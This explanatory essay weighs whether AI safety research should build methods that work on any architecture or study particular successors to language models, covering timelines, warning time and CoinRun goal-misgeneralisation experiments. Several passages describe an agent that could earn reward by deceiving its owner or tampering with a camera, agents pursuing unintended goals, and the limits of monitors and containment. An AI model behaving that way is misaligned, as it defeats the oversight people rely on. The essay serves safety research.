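# Preparing AI Safety for What Comes After Language Models: Methods for Any Architecture or Research on a Particular Successor

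## The two ways of preparing for a change in AI architecture

AI safety is the study of how to keep capable AI systems from doing serious harm. Most of its researchers work on large language models, which power today's chatbots and coding agents. Some of them expect that the first AI able to cause a catastrophe will have a quite different design. A team that holds this view can either work now on tests, controls and security measures that should work on AI of any design, or pick one plausible *successor*, a kind of AI that would replace language models as the basis for the most capable systems, and study its dangers before anyone builds a powerful version.

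The better choice depends partly on how much a successor would differ from a language model in the features that safety work relies on.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is an AI that developers pre-train to predict large amounts of text and other data, and then refine by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, so that the piece that came next gets a higher probability. Over trillions of such steps, the network learns grammar, facts, programming languages and much about how people reason and what they want, because this helps it predict the text.

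Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader or code scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, Kahn (2026) compares this to operant conditioning in psychology. The developer then normally freezes the weights and releases identical copies of the model.

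Language models may not stay frozen while in use. A November 2026 press release from Noeri, a company that two Stanford professors founded with $110 million, describes a system that keeps adjusting its instructions, its tools and in some cases the models' weights while it works, with a person approving each change. This is the company's own account of its product, but it suggests that a language model could acquire a property people associate with successors and remain a language model, which would make the two harder to separate.

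*Что будет после AGI* (2026) summarises in Russian an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind, who writes that current models are weak at continuous learning, modelling the surrounding world, making decisions and inventing new concepts. He writes that researchers disagree on whether extending present designs will fix these weaknesses. Most people who build candidate successors start from one or more of them.

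### Three candidate successors

All three candidates contain a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what will happen next, given an action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) formalises the setting as a loop between an agent and its environment. At time *t* the environment is in a state *s*ₜ. The agent takes an action *a*ₜ, and the environment moves to a new state with probability *P\**(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ). The agent sees only a partial observation *o*ₜ of the state, drawn from a second distribution, *O*(*o*ₜ | *s*ₜ). It maintains a belief, which is a probability for each state the environment might be in, and revises it by Bayes' rule as new observations arrive. The world model is the agent's learned approximation of *P\** and *O*. A good world model lets the agent predict the effects of an action before taking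 it.

The words "given an action" matter because a video generator can produce a convincing film of a cup falling off a table and still be useless for deciding whether to push the cup. The Shanghai team points out that a generator can produce realistic futures and still be an unreliable simulator if it doesn't correctly track hidden states or what an intervention would change. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and co-founder of the company World Labs, sorts world models into renderers that produce images, simulators that predict states and planners that propose actions. Worries about an AI pursuing its own goals apply mainly to planners and to agents that use a simulator to plan.

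**Model-based reinforcement learning** means learning to earn reward by planning with a world model. The agent acts, records what happened and trains its world model on the record. It then uses the model to estimate the reward each candidate action would bring, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The reward comes from a *reward function*, the code that scores what the agent does and so shapes the goals it learns. This code is easy to write for chess but much harder to write for an agent working in an office or a laboratory, and an agent that never trained on human writing has not absorbed the human preferences that could make up for what the code leaves out.

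One current version is OaK, short for "options and knowledge", from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. An option is an action that extends over time, such as walking to a door rather than moving one muscle. While constantly learning, an OaK agent would build an internal world model and use it to predict the long-run consequences of its options (钟, 2026, *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*). Sutton wants constant learning because of what he and his collaborator Khurram Javed call the "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's approximations need continual updating (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*).

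A **world-model planner** separates the learning from the goal. Developers first train the world model on video and sensor data, without any reward. When the system runs, a planner searches for actions whose predicted results best satisfy an objective the designers supply. The best-known proposal is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. Its world model predicts abstract representations instead of pixels or words. LeCun thinks predicting pixels wastes capacity on visual detail. The Shanghai team agrees that exact pixels should not be the goal, but wants to keep reconstruction to trace what a compressed representation has lost. This engineering dispute also affects oversight, because a person can look at a planned future if the system can render it as an image, whereas a purely abstract prediction is a list of numbers.

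Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically any intellectual task at a human level. Steven Byrnes uses the term **brain-like AGI** for AGI with learning algorithms like those of the human brain. In a broad sense this is also model-based reinforcement learning, though it would differ from any algorithm published so far. Most of the system would begin with no knowledge and learn throughout its life. Programmers would write a smaller part that supplies rewards, roughly as pain, hunger and social instincts do in people. Byrnes researches what to put in that part.

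The table describes pure types. Real systems may well be mixtures, for instance a planner that takes its instructions through a language model.

| Kind of AI | Does it work in text? | Does it keep learning after release? | Where do its goals come from? | How much computing power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Yes, often including its written reasoning | Usually not; copies share frozen weights | Human writing, then fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Data centres to train and serve the largest models |
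| Model-based reinforcement learner | Only if its environment does | Optional in general; the central aim at Sutton's Oak Lab | A reward function, and experience of what earns reward | In dispute: from data centres down to a target of 20 watts |
| World-model planner | Mainly video and sensor data; predictions may be abstract | Not by necessity, though some designers think physical tasks require it | An objective that designers supply to the planner | Heavy for training on internet video; running costs unsettled |
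| Brain-like AGI | Not at first; it would learn language as it learns other things | Yes, throughout its life | A reward function that plays the part of innate drives | Unknown |

The Shanghai team argues for continued learning in world-model planners because physical systems keep changing and the rarest and most dangerous failures may never appear in a fixed training set. A model trained once will therefore become outdated in a factory, unlike a model of quantum mechanics textbooks.

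The entries vary most in the computing power column. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that relies on reinforcement learning, has chosen Google Cloud's Vera Rubin chips for what it calls "superlearners". Language models use the same class of hardware. Oak Lab wants an agent that learns in real time on about 20 watts, which *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) gives as the power of a human brain. Nobody has built such an agent, and a brain's power draw is a poor guide to what silicon would need for the same job. Still, the difference would matter a great deal to safety, because governments and companies can watch a few hundred large data centres but could not watch every machine that draws as much power as a light bulb.

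### Who is building successors in 2026

LeCun's company, AMI Labs in Paris, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Observer reports that he plans to build world models that predict what happens next and choose actions on that basis, but cautions that "it's not going to happen next year." In September he said at Sciences Po in Paris that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, citing TechCrunch, reports that his co-founder Michael Rabbat described AMI as still researching and building, and gave no product plan or timetable.

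Ineffable Intelligence raised slightly more, $1.1 billion in April at a $5 billion valuation. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Kahn reports that by September Silver had hired six people as co-founders, three of whom had worked with him on AlphaStar, which beat top players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Reinforcement learning does not always involve a world model, so Ineffable's classification as a model-based learner is provisional. Sutton and Javed announced Oak Lab in July. Thore Graepel, another AlphaGo researcher, is in preliminary talks to raise tens of millions of dollars for a startup called Metis Reasoning, according to PYMNTS's *DeepMind Alumni Draw Investors Beyond Large Language Models*, which cites Bloomberg.

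World Labs has the most visible product but perhaps the weakest claim to be building a dangerous successor. The chipmaker AMD agreed in September to buy it for $8.2 billion in shares, and the companies expect to close the deal by the end of the year. Oreskovic (2026), in *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li*, presents the purchase as part of AMD's contest with Nvidia. World Labs' models generate and simulate 3D environments, and its product Marble turns source material into scenes that users can download, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*. In Li's terms, these models are renderers and simulators. One reason to keep them on the list is that another laboratory could train a planner inside them.

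The press also calls several of these companies "neolabs", along with other young laboratories such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. The name refers to a company's age and ambitions, so a neolab may or may not have moved on from language models.

### The two hedges

An *architecture-agnostic method* is a safety method that should work without any knowledge of how the AI works inside. There are three main kinds. Behavioural evaluation judges a system by what it does in tests. Black-box control limits and checks what an untrusted AI can do, using only its inputs, outputs and permissions. Containment uses security measures to keep a running AI inside its permitted environment.

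The best argument for investing in methods for any architecture is that it requires no forecast. A team that improves its sandboxes in 2026 does not need to know whether LeCun, Sutton or Byrnes is right about the future of AI. Even if all three are wrong and language models remain dominant, the work is useful immediately.

*Successor-specific research* is safety research on one candidate successor, done before that successor is powerful. The best argument for it is that some problems can be found by examining a system's design but not by watching its behaviour. For example, suppose a household agent has a reward function that gives reward whenever a camera detects that the owner looks pleased. In every test the agent tidies the kitchen and is polite, since that is the easiest way to please the owner. A researcher who reads the reward function can soon work out that the agent could also earn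 reward by deceiving the owner or tampering with the camera. A test will show this only if it offers a convincing opportunity and the agent is already capable enough to take it. By then the developers may have built a product around the faulty design, which would have been much easier to fix in a research prototype.

Research on a particular successor is a bet on one design. If a team studies brain-like AGI and a JEPA planner arrives first, some of the findings will carry over, but many will not. The research also risks a *capability externality*, which is harm that follows when safety research helps others build the dangerous system sooner. For example, working out how to give a brain-like agent stable motives may solve part of the problem of making it work at all.

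So the disagreement depends on two empirical questions: how many serious problems would go unnoticed in outside testing, and how many of the outside methods would still work after a change of architecture.

### How agnostic is agnostic?

Whether a method works on any architecture is a matter of degree. Even a method that uses no details of the architecture can depend on behaviors that language models happen to have.

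Most obviously, many behavioural evaluations depend on text. They present a written situation and grade a written reply. If a robot planner replaces the chatbot, there is no written reply to grade. Researchers can keep the idea behind the test, such as checking whether the system behaves differently when nobody seems to be watching, but they have to rebuild the test as an environment with objects, sensors and an incentive to misbehave. Even less carries over from monitors that read a model's written reasoning, because a planner may not produce any.

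The assumption that a model's weights stay fixed after release is easier to overlook. When a developer tests a frozen model and releases it, customers get the system the developer tested. An agent that learns on the job starts to drift from the tested version on its first day. A thousand copies in different workplaces would become a thousand somewhat different agents, none exactly the same as the one that passed testing. Testing would have to become something more like regular inspection, which today's evaluation budgets do not cover.

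Containment probably assumes the least about an AI's architecture. A firewall can block outgoing traffic regardless of what kind of network generated it. But a sandbox is only tolerable if the AI can do its job inside it, and an agent on Sutton's plan gets its intelligence from contact with the world while it runs. Tight containment would cut off much of that contact. The agent's owners would be under constant pressure to loosen the restrictions a little, and security engineers cannot remove that pressure by writing better code.

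Adapting general methods also takes time. After the successor has taken a definite shape, people still have to rebuild the tests, retrain the monitors and set new permissions. They have to finish within the *warning time*, the period between when a successor first shows clear promise and when it becomes dangerous. If converting a test suite takes a year and the warning time is six months, the suite will not be ready, however general the ideas behind it.

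## How likely a successor is and how much warning it would give

The value of research on a particular successor depends mainly on how likely a successor is to overtake language models before language models themselves become dangerous, and on how much warning it would give. If a successor is unlikely, a team that studies one is probably wasting its effort. If a successor is likely but would give ten years' warning, the team can wait to study it until its design has taken shape. Early research is most valuable when a successor is likely and would become dangerous soon after anyone took it seriously.

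Nobody has measured how likely a successor is or how much warning it would give. The published estimates rest on a rule of thumb, an analogy with the brain and a good deal of personal judgement, so it matters how each was made.

### An estimate from age alone

Many people think that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a new basic way of building AI, and conclude that it must be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) disputes the conclusion by asking how big a change AGI would need and how long a change of that size usually takes to arrive. Language models grew out of the transformer, a network design from 2017, which makes them nine years old. Modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, dates from about 2010, which makes it about sixteen years old. Alexander then applies Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted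 *t* years will last about *t* more.

The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose a paradigm will last *L* years in total and someone looks at it at a random moment, when it is *t* years old. The fraction of its life already over, *t*/*L*, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The paradigm ends within a further *T* years if *L* is smaller than *t* + *T*, which means that the fraction is larger than *t*/(*t* + *T*). The chance of that is

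*P*(end within *T* years) = 1 − *t*/(*t* + *T*) = *T*/(*t* + *T*).

This equals one half when *T* = *t*, so the median remaining life is the present age. It equals one quarter when *T* = *t*/3. That gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as language models within three years, and of one as large as deep learning within about five. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to reach AGI unaided think this will happen in roughly the same period.

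| Counting from | Age in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chatbots refined with human feedback, 2022 | 4 years | 1.3 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

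All four starting dates come from Alexander's list of landmarks, and the choice of date affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Alexander is not consistent about which one he uses. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) he counts from 2019, when most people think the era of scaling began, and gets a 22% chance that the present trend ends within two years (2/(7 + 2)). The last column deserves as much attention as the third, because the formula that gives a one-in-four chance of a new paradigm by 2029 also gives a one-in-four chance that nothing as important as the transformer appears before 2053.

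One can test the rule on past advances. In 1976 the multi-layer perceptron, an early network with several layers, was nine years old, so the rule gave even odds of a successor by 1985. The next landmark on Alexander's list came in 2010, and the rule gave a 21% chance of a wait at least that long. In 2016, when deep learning was six years old, the rule gave a one-in-seven chance of an equally big advance within a year, and the transformer arrived in 2017. Neither result is improbable enough to refute the rule, but a forecast consistent with both a 34-year wait and a one-year wait is not much use for setting a research budget.

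The assumption about a random moment is also doubtful. Alexander defends it with the example of a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. If a sign says the geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, the visitor should expect another eruption fairly soon, and if it says 100,000 years ago, the visitor should expect a long wait. But he recommends the rule only for "true ignorance", and people know more than that about AI. They know that the number of researchers has grown very fast, and that companies working on alternatives to language models now have plenty of money.

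Alexander thinks this growth will bring the next paradigm sooner, so he treats his figures as an upper bound on the wait. He responds to the worry that researchers have already made the easy discoveries by arguing that in most fields a growing workforce makes up for this and keeps the time between advances roughly constant. If so, Lindy's Law is the wrong rule, because the next advance would become more likely every year if advances came at regular intervals, and its likelihood would not depend on the present paradigm's age if they came at random at a steady average rate.

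His account of how a change would happen doesn't fit the formula well either. He expects the leading laboratories to stay with language models for as long as extra computing power improves them. If it stops doing so, he expects a few months of confusion while they try the alternatives they already have, and then renewed progress. So the date would depend on when language models stop improving, and their age would be little help in predicting it. His account also implies that there would be little warning. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres now exist. A laboratory that adopted a new design in 2030 could train a brain-sized version of it almost at once.

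Alexander's estimate is a good reason to doubt that a new paradigm must be decades away, but it doesn't settle whether AGI needs one. In the comments on an essay by Byrnes, one reader estimates that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that language models with reinforcement learning on top were the main route, which leaves roughly a third for everything else. The reader calls this estimate poorly considered but finds it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%.

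### Byrnes's argument for a sudden arrival

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) makes the most detailed case for a short warning. Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away and doubts that anyone will get there in under five, whereas Alexander's formula gives a 24 to 36% chance within five years. But Byrnes thinks the new kind of AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years at most. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

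Byrnes describes the cortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, as more or less uniform, with about 100 million repeating units of six or so layers each. He says it runs a learning algorithm that starts from random settings. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that language models lack.

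Byrnes guesses that an AI as able and as fast as a person would need about one consumer graphics card, even to train from scratch. He also puts the computing power needed at a thousandth of what developers used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, so his figure comes to about 2 × 10²². A commenter estimates that the brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that this many cost about $200,000 in mid-2025. At the same price, Byrnes's AI would cost about $13,000 to train. Tens of thousands of groups could afford that, which would make it very hard to keep such systems secure. Byrnes bases his guess on his views about what the brain computes, which he defends elsewhere.

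He also estimates that superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research once the new paradigm does anything impressive. *AI 2027*, a scenario about the growth of language models, puts the research for the same stretch at millions of person-years.

The difference comes from imitation. A language model learns from human text, so it becomes useful early and then improves gradually. A brain-like learner would have to work things out for itself, as deaf children in Nicaragua did when they grew up without a grammatical language and created one. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Making AlphaZero as good as a skilled player took a lot of work, but making it better than any human took very little more. In the same way, nearly all the work on a brain-like AI would come before outsiders had reason to notice it. Its developers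 could then add neurons, run it faster or make copies. Byrnes thinks a single training run might even take it from unremarkable to better than any human.

The cortex proves that a learning algorithm with these abilities exists, but it is much weaker evidence that people will discover the algorithm all at once. The prediction of a short warning depends on a sudden discovery.

### Objections to the sudden arrival

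Byrnes raises the objection that if a far better paradigm existed, someone would already have found it. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise large profits, but notes that nobody put wheels on suitcases for a long time and that the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. His main answer is again the cortex, a learning algorithm that researchers have failed to explain despite decades of work and billions of dollars. This shows that an important idea can stay hidden, but it also gives a reason to expect a long wait. As one commenter points out, neuroscience is an old field, and language models fizzling out would not mean that researchers are one insight away from the brain's method.

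Another commenter observes that several rivals to the transformer, including Mamba and RWKV, match it but don't clearly beat it. This might mean that all learning algorithms run into the same limit and that most gains come from scale. Someone else replies that the limit may come from the approach these designs share. That reply seems right to me, if incomplete, since they all learn to predict the same kind of text.

 

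Byrnes adds that even familiar designs turn computing power into performance at different rates. The 2020 "Scaling Laws" paper shows this for transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network.

The most serious objection is that technologies usually work badly before they work well. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in the comments that the first version of the new paradigm will be weak and inefficient, run on a very large cluster, and be combined with language models, so progress would look fairly continuous. He also disputes the AlphaZero comparison. Programs took many years to pass through the human range in chess and Go, and he estimates that AlphaZero's method needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to get from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one. He thinks improving efficiency will be the slow part, because early versions might need a thousand times as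 much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime.

Byrnes doubts that mixing in imitation would help. If Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, she asks what he means. A module that made her repeat Bob's words whenever the same situation arose would hinder her learning. He also asks what the bottleneck could be, since it would have to allow impressive results yet hold back superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers get stuck on a detail, they can look for it in some 100,000 papers on how the brain works.

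Much of this dispute depends on how much the first working version would cost. At the mid-2025 price, a thousand human lifetimes of computation cost about $200 million. Only a large company or a government would pay that, and other people would have a fair chance of noticing. If Byrnes is right about the $13,000, even Greenblatt's factor of 300 raises the cost to only about $4 million, and the objection adds very little time.

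A related objection is that the brain's algorithm may consist of many separate innovations, say twenty, because evolution improves things in small steps that are each useful in themselves. Researchers who had found eight of them might have a mediocre AGI and years of work ahead. Byrnes answers that an AI with parts missing would do nothing that language models cannot already do, so nobody would find it impressive. Another commenter supports him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it gradually, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

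Byrnes's estimate of the warning time is short partly because he counts a successor as promising only once it can do things that language models can't. As language models improve, a successor has to be more capable to meet that standard, so it is closer to superintelligence when it does. Safety researchers could start counting earlier, from small-scale results that matter to specialists but not to customers. That would give them more time but also many false alarms.

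Few people in the thread accept the extreme version. One commenter gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 top-end chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. They give about 10% to a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% to such a jump at any point before extreme superintelligence. The larger estimates matter more for planning, because a jump of that size could overtake a safety team even if it happened inside a big, well-known laboratory.

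### LeCun's forecast

LeCun is as sure as Byrnes that language models will fall short, though he has a different successor in mind. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he does consider language models useful.

CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI* sets out his favourite argument in Vietnamese. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, at about three bytes each. That is up to roughly 100 terabytes, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, which also comes to around 100 terabytes. So a small child has taken in as much raw data as the largest models, and that data came from the physical world.

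The arithmetic is correct, but bytes are a poor measure of what a learner gets from its data. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and people blind from birth grow up as intelligent as anyone else without any of those 100 terabytes. The argument is stronger as a claim about particular skills. According to IT之家's *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*, which relays The Korea Herald, LeCun said in Seoul in October that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere. The teenager has already spent years watching how objects move, which is why LeCun wants to give machines a world model.

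He is much vaguer about dates, and has said little except that his own kind of system is more than a year away. He has deep expertise but also a company to promote. His forecast is evidence that a successor will arrive at some point, but a planner can learn almost nothing from it about how much warning there will be.

### Are language models stalling?

Language models are not levelling off on the usual measures. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and METR warned that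 its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Alexander recounts that a team from Wharton fitted curves to METR's data early in 2026 and predicted that progress would soon level off, but the next model released did not fit the prediction.

Mathematics has moved even faster. In June 2025 a commenter under Byrnes's essay complained that o3, then one of OpenAI's best models, answered more than 95% of requests for a non-trivial proof with a faulty one. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems with answers that a computer can check, appeared the next month, and the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

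Byrnes has changed his wording in response to such progress but kept his conclusion. In June 2026 he added a note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023) saying he regrets the word "plateau". He writes that chess engines get better every year and nobody expects them to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and always remain bad at others that matter more. LeCun also allows for uneven progress, granting that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable.

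This position is coherent, and the METR and FrontierMath results do not refute it, because both use well-defined tasks with clear success criteria. But a sceptic who treats every new success as another case like chess has to name something that language models will not do. Byrnes says they will never found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. A commenter objects that hardly any human could do that either. Byrnes replies that he means it as an example of how much room remains above current AI, and that his definition of AGI is different. A run of successes on shorter tasks should still lower anyone's confidence that a successor will reach AGI before language models do, if only because it leaves the successor less time.

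### If language models invent the successor

However, strong language models might bring about a successor sooner by doing the research that leads to it. Alexander expects AI research to speed up further once AIs can contribute to it. In that case, good results for language models would be evidence against a successor in the near term but for one soon afterwards.

Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, in the same class as programming libraries and search engines, so people will still make the discovery. If he is wrong, he doesn't think it matters much, because he is concerned with what happens after the change, whoever brings it about.

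It does matter for warning time. A language model able to invent a new paradigm would probably have to match good human researchers first, and the public would notice that and have a general warning of large changes. But there could be less warning of the successor itself than Byrnes supposes. If one agent did the work of one researcher, 1,560 agents could do 30 person-years of work in a week, although they would still have to wait for experiments to finish. A team that planned to study the successor once it appeared would have no time to do so, and would depend on work it had done beforehand or on help from the same language models.

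### What would change the estimates

Alexander's view would gain support if language models stopped improving and a large laboratory moved its biggest training run to another design within months. Several years of stagnation with no replacement would count heavily against it.

Physical work would be the most informative test of LeCun's central claim. It would seriously weaken the claim if a robot controlled mainly by a language model learned an unfamiliar household job in an afternoon. His best evidence so far would be one of AMI's planners doing the same when language models of its size could not. The sign that language models can be inventors would be a learning algorithm that agents devised with little human direction and that laboratories then chose over their own.

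Greenblatt's prediction of a gradual change is the easiest to check in advance. It implies that brain-inspired methods will first yield modest gains, on large clusters and in combination with language models. Several years of such gains would make a sudden arrival much less likely. Byrnes's view is harder to test in time, because he expects only a niche field with toy demonstrations and a few enthusiasts before the change, and a field that will never succeed looks much the same. A cheap system that teaches itself a new subject to expert level would settle the matter, but on his timetable superintelligence would then be at most two years away.

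## Behavioural tests on an agent that is not a language model

Some safety researchers expect behavioural evaluations to work unchanged on a successor to language models. If they are right, today's tests for dangerous skills, hidden goals and deception, and the software that runs those tests, would suit a planner or a brain-like learner just as well. They make the same claim, more cautiously, about much other safety research on language models.

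Part of this is open to checking now, because researchers have already run behavioural tests on agents that never saw a word of text.

### The agents that ignored the coin

CoinRun is a simple two-dimensional video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, gets past monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. A program can generate any number of levels, and researchers use the game to measure how well an agent handles levels it has never seen. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agents were neural networks that received only the pixels on the screen. They earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, so the reward function was exactly what the designers intended. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next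 to a wall.

The team then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*: an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. They consider it more dangerous than incompetence, because a skilled agent with the wrong goal can do far more damage than an incompetent one. The experiment is still a standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how an AI can come to have goals its developers did not want.

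Ordinary tests could not have revealed the fault. The usual test ran the agent on new levels from the same generator, which also had the coin at the right-hand end. On these levels, an agent that seeks coins behaves the same as one that just runs right. Training on more levels doesn't help either. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with about 100 million training levels, a different training algorithm and a network with a memory, and their agents also ran past the coin.

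The score alone can mislead even after someone has moved the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. This doesn't show that the agent was seeking the coin, because a crude program that only moves right and jumps at random got it in 55.50%, as the coin often lies in the way. The trained agent probably did slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Shah and colleagues confirmed that their agents were not seeking the coin by making it invisible, which left the agents' scores almost unchanged.

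Both "run right" and "go to the wall" would explain these results. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues first looked at the critic, the part of the network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest near the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference, which suggests that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. Then they tried a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. This behavioural test showed that its goal was to run right, contrary to what the critic's estimates had suggested.

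This supports a good part of the claim, because the same test exposed the same fault in two quite different networks, and nobody needed to know how either one worked. But somebody had to think of moving the coin, and the idea came from knowing what all the training levels had in common. CoinRun's training levels had one suspicious regularity. The training data for an agent that learns from years of video or factory work could have thousands, and no tester will have a complete list of them.

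### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a general version of the problem. Suppose two goals lead to exactly the same best behaviour in every training situation but to very different behaviour in some other situation. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal everywhere will get the highest possible score in training, so its score gives no basis for rejecting it. In the new situation, it will pursue the wrong goal just as skilfully and do very badly by the intended one.

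In practice, the revealing situations may be rare in training rather than absent. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) calculate how rare they must be for training to still produce an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose each level is scored between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 point in each conflicting level and nothing in the others, so its average loss is at most α. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average. If α ≤ ε, training could therefore end with this agent. With ε = 0.01, up to 1% of training levels could contain the conflict without ruling the agent out.

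The theorem concerns what can happen, but the experiments give some reason to hope that it often won't. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at seeking it. Shah and colleagues found that spreading coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to make agents pursue them anywhere. They caution that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the fault is.

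*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether researchers can predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments from how it was trained, a more useful question for anyone preparing for a successor. The study compares more than 100 training pipelines and tests each on over 250 new environments. With reliable predictions, testers would know where to look.

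Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to automate part of the testing, in which an adversary program searches for the levels where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If a mouse in a maze ignores the cheese and always runs to the corner, the adversary moves the cheese out of the corner, and the mouse then trains on that maze. They prove that an agent whose worst shortfall is close to the minimum will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels. In their experiments, agents trained with existing versions of the method were more robust than agents trained in the ordinary way, though some still learned the wrong goal.

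The search uses only the agent's scores, so it should work on any architecture. But the search needs a simulator that includes the revealing situations, and a reward function that is correct in all of them. Researchers have both for a maze, but nobody has a correct reward function for everything that might happen in a household.

Looking inside the agent sometimes shows which test to run. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses its moves with a decision tree, a set of rules that a person can read. It trained on a grid with the goal always in the top right corner and the lava always in the same place. Reading the rules showed that the agent had learned this one layout instead of the general task. This predicted the failure that followed, in which the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. However, getting stuck is closer to incompetence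 than to skilful pursuit of a wrong goal, and any candidate successor would be far harder to read.

### What 1,000 clean trials prove

Suppose developers put a new system through 1,000 trials and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. Let *p* be the true chance of a dangerous act in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

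(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is about 3/*n*.

For 1,000 trials this gives about 0.3%. The derivation does not depend on how the system works, so behavioural evaluation is architecture-agnostic in the sense that the same bound holds for a language model, a planner and a CoinRun agent.

The guarantee is also weaker than most people would guess, since a failure rate of 0.3% means about 30 failures in 10,000 uses.

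| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this still allows in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 30 |
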